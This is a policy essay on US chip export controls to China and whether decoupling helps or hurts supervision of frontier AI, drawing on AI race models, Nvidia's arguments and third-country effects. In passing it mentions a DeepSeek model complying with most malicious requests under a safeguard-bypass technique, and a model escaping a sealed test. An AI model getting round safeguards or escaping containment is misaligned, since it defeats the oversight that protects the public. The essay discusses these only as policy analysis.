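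Limiting a rival's military use of AI is mostly a separate goal from supervising frontier AI. According to Anthropic, China's military has used DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. Chhabra (2025) told a Senate committee that American military and intelligence leadership may depend on winning at the AI frontier, and that computing power is the only one of three critical resources in which China meaningfully lags. These may be good reasons to withhold chips, but weakening a rival's military AI doesn't improve supervision of it. The two goals are connected in one way. Barnett expects states to resist inspections of military data centres, so fewer chips in a rival's armed forces would mean fewer in places that inspectors can't enter.

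Another of Amodei's reasons does concern supervision. He argues that Chinese projects would run alignment risks that American companies are working to prevent. Anthropic cites a CAISI test in which a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common technique for getting around safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. The difference is large, but it concerns misuse by customers. It is weak evidence of which country's developers are more likely to lose control of a model, and the worst known break-ins of 2026 involved American ones.

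Depending less on a rival's supplies can help indirectly, because it makes a government freer to enforce its rules. Washington, for example, delayed additions to its trade blacklist to avoid tension with Beijing. With an American supply of rare earths, it would have less reason to fear Chinese retaliation. This is an argument for refusing to rely on China, however, and denying chips to China makes retaliation more likely before that supply exists.

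### When the case holds

The case for denying a rival technology is strongest when the rival needs a long time to build a substitute and the leader has a definite use for that time. Neither condition is certain. CSIS relayed reports that Huawei was aiming for volume production with EUV by 2027, while later reporting put the first working chips between 2028 and 2030. Rhodium's projections for 2030 also depend heavily on how fast Chinese chip production grows.

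Some of the possible uses fit into that period. Congress could pass a speed limit within a year or two, and governments could start registering chips and inspecting large data centres. Monitoring features built into chips would probably arrive too late, since Ansari estimates that they will come into wide use between 2031 and 2034. If a Chinese EUV supply chain works by 2028, equipment controls will have given governments enough time for laws and inspections but not for more advanced verification methods.

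The other countries that make chipmaking tools also have to keep cooperating, and Beijing has to respond to its disadvantage without escalating. Bauschard cites a warning that if China's leaders thought American companies were close to AI that matches human abilities, they might move against Taiwan or attack the American effort before the advantage became permanent. A war over Taiwan would endanger the factories on which the American lead depends.

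Denial would be more useful if it led to an agreement, because both sides could then slow down without reducing anyone's lead. Anthropic expects talks with China to go best when the American advantage is large. Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China won't accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that Washington should threaten to restrict trade to get a mutual one. That threat works only if China gains something by agreeing. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, instead wants to seek coordination while "holding the line on export controls". Chinese researchers quoted by Stan complain that this asks for cooperation and containment at once. Their complaint is self-interested, but a government that expects the same restrictions whether or not it cooperates has less reason to cooperate.

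Washington may also find it hard to tell when its lead has ended. CSIS expects China to hide important advances in chipmaking until they are ready, and thinks the United States might discover them one or two years late. Chinese models would give some warning, but if developers stopped releasing them, the United States could keep relying on a 12-month lead it no longer had.

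## The case against decoupling

Opponents of decoupling think it weakens supervision of frontier AI more than it strengthens it. They argue that Washington loses influence over Chinese developers when it stops selling them chips, and that hostility makes both sides less careful. They also say that researchers and regulators who stop meeting miss each other's warnings, and that third countries respond by building AI under rules of their own.

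### Selling chips to keep influence

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, is the best-known advocate of selling. He told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that the United States does best when the world builds its AI infrastructure on American technology (*Statement of Jensen Huang*, 2026). Two days earlier, according to Business Today's *US chip restrictions could strengthen Huawei*, he had told members of the House that restrictions give companies such as Huawei "a protected home market" in which to grow and develop competing standards. He compared the danger to 5G mobile networks, where Huawei became a leading supplier.

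Nvidia would profit if Congress accepted Jensen Huang's case for selling chips to China. ABC News' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026) notes that he complained last year that China's $50 billion AI market was effectively closed to American companies. He could still be right that the sales would help the US.

His argument is relevant to supervision only if Chinese developers keep depending on American chips when they can buy them, that dependence gives Washington influence, and Washington uses that influence to make AI development safer.

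Huang expects the dependence to last because developers rarely change platforms. In an April 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he compared Nvidia's software to x86 and ARM, processor designs that have lasted for decades partly because they take so much work to replace. Patel objected that Tesla and Apple sold well in China for years without locking anyone in. American labs also already switch between chips. Anthropic, for example, runs its models on Nvidia's, Amazon's and Google's. Huang replied that each change takes a lot of work. The evidence from China supports both of them. DeepSeek's failure to train R2 on Huawei chips shows how hard switching is, while Alibaba's training on its own chips suggests that a determined company can do it.

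The bigger problem for Huang is that Chinese developers don't decide whether to buy Nvidia chips. James reports that Chinese officials left H200 orders unanswered for eight months, and that Huang told investors Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to zero. Even Mueller, who thinks the controls are building the rival Washington fears, points out in *Jensen Huang saga hides America's big chip blunder* that Beijing discourages its companies from buying Nvidia chips and launched a $47 billion semiconductor fund in May 2024.

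The developers are still very short of chips. James describes a leaked transcript in which DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May that he had wanted 200,000 Huawei chips to train a frontier model and got 16,000. He reportedly expected the shortage to last about three years. DeepSeek has not confirmed that the transcript is genuine, but high server prices also suggest a shortage. The AZB's *600,000 Nvidia H200 Chips Await Shipment to China Amid Beijing’s Import Curbs* reports that by late October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 20 million yuan for servers with Nvidia's banned Blackwell chips. Chinese companies would therefore probably depend on Nvidia until about 2029 if both governments allowed it, but Beijing can end that dependence at any time by refusing imports.

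Dossier's *Jensen Huang is a patriot, and he has a genuine strategy*, a partisan defence of Huang, responds that every order Nvidia wins takes revenue from a Chinese chipmaker, and that a chipmaker living on subsidies is weaker than one with paying customers. But in 2026 Huawei can't fill the orders it already has, so a sale by Nvidia mostly adds to China's total compute and takes little revenue from Huawei. The argument will become stronger if Chinese production catches up with demand.

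### Leverage that nobody uses for safety

Huang doesn't claim that selling chips to Chinese developers gives the US government control over what their models do, even if the developers stay dependent on American technology. When Patel asked how building on that technology would stop them from using a more advanced model for cyberattacks, Huang said, "There's no guarantee either way." He later recommended talks between researchers and between governments.

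A supplier can still threaten to stop supplying. Dossier compares chips to rare earths, where China gained great leverage over the United States by exporting more than anyone else. This is a fair account of how dependence arises, but China used that leverage in a trade dispute. The United States has used its leverage over chips in a similar way, taking 25% of H200 sales without setting conditions on how buyers train or test their models.

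The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 came closer to using chip sales for supervision. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* explains that data-centre companies seeking its exemptions would have had to track and regularly report on their advanced chips and closed model weights worldwide. Rhodium Group also infers that the rule was meant to make other countries dependent on American infrastructure before China could offer an alternative. Washington would have learned much more about the world's compute from these reports, but their purpose was to stop diversion to China, and the Trump administration never enforced the rule.

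If a government doesn't use its leverage for safety, it has at best an option to supervise later. That option could be worth having, because a modest safety condition would be enough. Washington could license H200 exports to China only for companies that test any model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP for dangerous abilities and report serious incidents to their own regulator. Beijing might accept this, since Chinese policy already lists loss of control as a risk and the reports would go to Chinese officials.

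The US government can't attach a new condition to chips that have already been exported, but a cloud provider can add one when a customer renews its rental. The dependence argument therefore supports renting chips, or selling them in small batches, much better than it supports the large outright sales that Nvidia wants.

### A model of a dangerous race

Another argument against decoupling is that it makes a race more hostile, and that hostile competitors take fewer precautions. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of such a race, in which precautions slow a team down.

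Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. If it doesn't, a disaster hurts everyone.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus enmity. The team doesn't mind who wins if enmity is 0, but considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if enmity is 1.

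If two teams know each other's capability, the result is

leader's safety = the smaller of 1 and lead ÷ enmity

chance of disaster = 1 − leader's safety

where the lead is the difference in capability. The paper only sketches the reasoning, but the steps are short. Call the leader's safety level s. The follower starts behind by the lead, so to win it has to choose a safety level below s − lead. Winning then gives it a payoff of almost s − lead. If it stays behind, the leader succeeds with probability s, which the follower values at (1 − enmity) × s. Overtaking is worthwhile only if

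s − lead > (1 − enmity) × s

which simplifies to s > lead ÷ enmity. The leader can take precautions up to that level without tempting the follower to overtake. It has no reason to take fewer, because it would win anyway and only make a disaster more likely.

With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%. If enmity falls to 0.5, safety rises to 0.6 and the chance of disaster falls to 40%. In the second case, the follower could overtake only by cutting its own safety below 0.3, for a payoff of less than 0.3, while staying behind gives it 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3.

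### What decoupling does to the race

In this model, a larger lead makes the race safer and more enmity makes it more dangerous. Decoupling probably increases both, so it reduces the risk only if the lead grows by a larger proportion than enmity does. If decoupling raises the lead from 0.3 to 0.4 and enmity from 0.5 to 0.6, the chance of disaster falls from 40% to 33%. If enmity instead rises to 0.8, the chance increases to 50%.

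The case for decoupling implied that strict enforcement might lengthen the American lead from 6–9 months to 10–17 months, an increase of roughly 65% to 90%. A lead in months is not the same as capability in the model, but if the two grew in proportion, enmity would have to rise by about two-thirds or more to cancel the benefit. Enmity already well above 0.6 could not rise that much, because the paper's scale stops at 1. Decoupling therefore seems less risky when the rivalry is already bitter, since there is less goodwill to lose.

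Later work gives a reason to distrust that conclusion. Armstrong and colleagues assume that only the winner can cause a disaster, and that a follower far enough behind gives up. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) examines when states use a technology before they have learned to make it safe. A follower that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, holds back unless it catches up with the leader. When hostility is intense, the effect of a lead can reverse. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) summarises an earlier version of this research as finding that a larger gap reduces risk when hostility is low but increases it when hostility is high. If that is right, denying chips to a bitter rival could be the most dangerous case.

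Supporters of decoupling can reply that the hostility came first and led to the export controls. Presidents Trump and Xi met three times in 2026 and agreed to talks on AI risks even as Washington tightened some controls, so restrictions don't rule out cooperation. This is good evidence about diplomatic relations, but enmity in these models measures how much worse off a country is when its rival wins, and it can be high even between governments that are polite to each other.

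Decoupling could directly raise enmity in this sense. A country that expects to buy the winner's chips and use its models loses less by coming second. If China expects the United States to cut it off from both, an American victory looks much worse to Beijing. *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a 2025 essay in the Cairo Review, also warns that Beijing might act against Taiwan to prevent that victory.

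People who favour racing often describe it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) objects that one side's choice affects the other's. If racing makes the opponent more likely to race, a government deciding whether to speed up has to count that response as a drawback. This seems right in general, but it is less clear how much American restraint would change Chinese plans for self-reliance that predate the controls.

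*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues against relying on fear of a shared catastrophe to restrain both sides, even when the danger is great. In ordinary investment theory, a company facing a costly and irreversible mistake does well to wait. But when the winner gains a large advantage, waiting risks coming second, and in the paper's model the players deploy early however large the catastrophe would be. Governments would have less reason to hurry if they could agree to share the benefits of advanced AI, since sharing would shrink the winner's advantage. Such a promise is harder to believe between blocs that no longer trade in the technology.

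### Whether it helps to know how a rival is doing

Decoupling also reduces what each side knows about the other. Surprisingly, Armstrong and colleagues find that this can make a race safer. They draw each team's capability at random and compare three cases. If two teams' capabilities lie anywhere between 0 and 2 and enmity is 1, their equations give these chances of disaster:

| What the teams know | Chance of disaster |
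|---|---|
| Neither team's capability | 0% |
| Only their own | 33% |
| Both teams' | 42% |

A team that knows only its own capability cuts corners when it is weak, so the winner will have cut corners only if both teams are weak. When each team can also see the other's capability, even a strong leader cuts corners if the follower is close behind. A team that knows nothing about either team's capability can't tell whether cutting corners would help. Real developers know a good deal about their own abilities, so the comparison between the first two cases matters more. However, teams that know about each other are safer when enmity is low and capability matters less than risk-taking.

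Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck. In their model the team with the higher score only has a better chance of winning:

chance of winning = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−m × lead in score))

The number m is the race's decisiveness. A team that leads by 0.1 in score wins 62% of the time if m is 5 and 88% if m is 20. As m grows without limit, the team with the higher score always wins, and the formula for the leader's safety becomes the same as in the original model.

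More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because teams gain more from a small cut in precautions. Decisiveness also determines whether the race is safer when teams know each other's capability. In one worked example, this knowledge makes the race riskier only when decisiveness (m) is above about 6. Below that, teams that discover they are far apart compete less, and this outweighs the danger from teams that discover they are close.

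The race to build long-range missiles in the 1950s shows how ignorance of a rival's progress can speed up a race. Emery-Xu and colleagues recount that Soviet leaders exaggerated their arsenal, hoping that the United States would give up. The US Air Force privately estimated in 1957 that the Soviet Union might have hundreds of missiles by 1959, and Washington built its own as fast as it could. In 1961 it learned that the Soviet Union had four missiles to its own 40. An American government that overestimated a closed-off Chinese AI programme could make the same mistake. Emery-Xu and colleagues give the space race as an opposite example, in which knowledge of a rival's progress led the United States to speed up an unhurried programme after the public launch of Sputnik in 1957.

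How decisive the AI race is depends on what the winner gets. If the first developer to automate AI research pulls away, a lead of a few weeks could matter enormously, and hiding capabilities might make both sides calmer. If followers keep catching up within six to nine months, as they have so far, the race is less decisive and better information should help. Neither model can settle which of these will happen.

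Even in a decisive race, the result is not an argument against inspections or incident reports, because the models cover only what happens when teams learn how capable their rivals are. They leave out cases where a government learns that its rival is testing AI systems properly, or learns how to prevent an accident the rival has already had. Information about safety could reduce the danger even when information about capability increases it, although inspectors would find it hard to collect safety information without also learning something about capability.

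Emery-Xu and colleagues also relax the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. The more the loser's precautions matter, the less careful both sides become, because each bears the full burden of its own precautions but gets only part of the benefit. AI development looks more like this version. A lab that is nine months behind can still lose control of a model during a test, so Washington can't make itself safe just by staying ahead.

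### Losing contact

Huang told Patel that dialogue between American and Chinese AI researchers was "glaringly missing" and blamed the American attitude to China. The Cairo Review essay makes the stronger claim that American policy has blocked progress towards international rules for AI safety, because no rules can gain worldwide acceptance without China.

Contact could help in several ways. If two testing institutes get different scores from the same test on the same model, comparing the scores shows that one institute has made a mistake. A developer whose model has escaped from a sealed test can tell other developers how it did so before their models do the same. Regulators who already know each other are more likely to believe each other's warnings. All of this depends on people sharing embarrassing information, which they are less likely to do if they expect the other side to use it against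 them.

The objection is that chip controls don't forbid cooperation on AI safety. China signed the Bletchley Declaration a year after the first American controls on AI chips. The Cairo Review article also gives a first-hand account of a closed-door meeting in Paris in February 2025, at which China presented a new network of safety organisations, and of a panel there on how developers could keep working together on safety. It is therefore too strong to say that the controls have blocked cooperation.

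Opponents of the controls reply that contact would have gone further without them. The *Qiushi* essay on AI governance similarly says that the controls erode the trust countries need for joint risk assessments. This may be true, but Beijing has an obvious interest in saying so, and the effect of the controls is hard to separate from earlier trends. Collaboration between American and Chinese AI researchers, relative to what their output would predict, was already declining some twenty years before the controls. Those figures also cover all AI papers, and joint safety work, a small part of the total, could have fallen faster or held up better. A count of joint safety papers, shared tests and exchanged incident reports before and after October 2022 would be much better evidence than the general trend.

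The effect of the controls is easier to trace among engineers. In October 2022, American rules forced the toolmakers Lam Research, KLA and Applied Materials to withdraw their service engineers from China's advanced chip lines immediately. Rhodium Group reported in early 2025 that the Netherlands and Japan had restricted spare parts and upgrades but still let their companies service machines already in Chinese factories. Those companies argued that if they left, Chinese engineers would take over the work, and foreigners would lose valuable insight into how the factories used the machines and how quickly they were improving.

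An engineer who visits a chip factory every month may have a good idea of what share of the dies on a wafer work, which satellites can't show. That knowledge could be very useful to anyone trying to count Huawei's chips. But a government would still have to get it from the engineer's employer, which may not want to risk losing customers by sharing it.

The engineers also help the factory make more chips. Rhodium Group cites reports that SMIC had raised the yield on its Ascend production line from 20% to 40% in a year, which doubles the number of working chips from the same wafers, and argues that continued foreign support helps SMIC improve. A government that allowed servicing to get a better count of China's chips would also help China make more of them, which is probably not worthwhile if the government mainly wants to limit that production.

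### The drift of third countries

Governments outside the United States and China have to plan data centres years ahead, and American policy has changed direction several times since 2025. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) calls the result the worst of both worlds for America's partners, in which a president relaxes controls while Congress tries to tighten them. It advises middle powers to be careful about entrusting their security to AI systems they don't control, and describes the growth of national AI projects as a response to this.

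The November 2026 rule on remote access has given them another reason. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) relays reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries. Dell and Supermicro have reportedly told customers there that they can't deliver servers already on order. Some data-centre owners with Chinese tenants are reportedly trying to sell their Nvidia chips, and banks are said to have paused lending to such projects.

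A country that wants to stop relying on American technology needs another supplier. Rhodium Group noted that American policy assumed Chinese suppliers would be occupied with domestic demand, because SMIC couldn't make enough chips even for the Chinese market. That assumption has held up fairly well. DeepSeek could get only 16,000 of the 200,000 Huawei chips it wanted, so a data-centre company in Malaysia is unlikely to do better. Huang's warning that Huawei will spread Chinese standards abroad is therefore premature for chips. It applies sooner to open-weight models, which developers in any country can download. Huang told Patel that it would be a "horrible outcome" if those models came to run best on foreign hardware.

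If third countries do go their own way, more authorities have to agree before a rule covers everyone. If each government independently had a 90% chance of accepting an agreement (an invented figure), two governments would both accept 81% of the time, but six would all accept only 53%. More competitors also make the race in Armstrong and colleagues' model more dangerous when everyone's capability is known. With capabilities between 0 and 1 and enmity of 1, the average chance of disaster rises from 67% with two teams to 83% with five.

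These examples make the problem look bigger than it is for frontier training. The United States and China control most of the world's AI computing power, so an agreement between the two would cover most of the developers that matter. Few national AI projects are likely to produce a competitor to either. The number of authorities matters more for rules about who may rent chips or use a model, because a customer refused in one country can try another. Chatham House warns that when countries act alone, people use the gaps between their rules to get around controls.

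National projects can also help supervision. A government with its own data centres and technical staff can test foreign models itself, as Japan did with GLM-5.3, instead of relying on what Washington or Beijing says they can do. Chatham House even argues that an AI system is harder to circumvent, corrupt or collapse if nobody controls every layer of it. That argument is in tension with its call for coordinated controls, because every extra owner is another party that has to agree to them. The two are compatible only if the countries diversifying their suppliers also adopt common rules.

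Much of this drift comes from unpredictability, which Washington could reduce without lifting its restrictions on China. It could guarantee allies access for a fixed number of years, publish the conditions for access and stop changing them at short notice. Even under strict rules, a Malaysian data-centre owner would have less reason to look for another supplier if it knew which customers it could serve and for how long.
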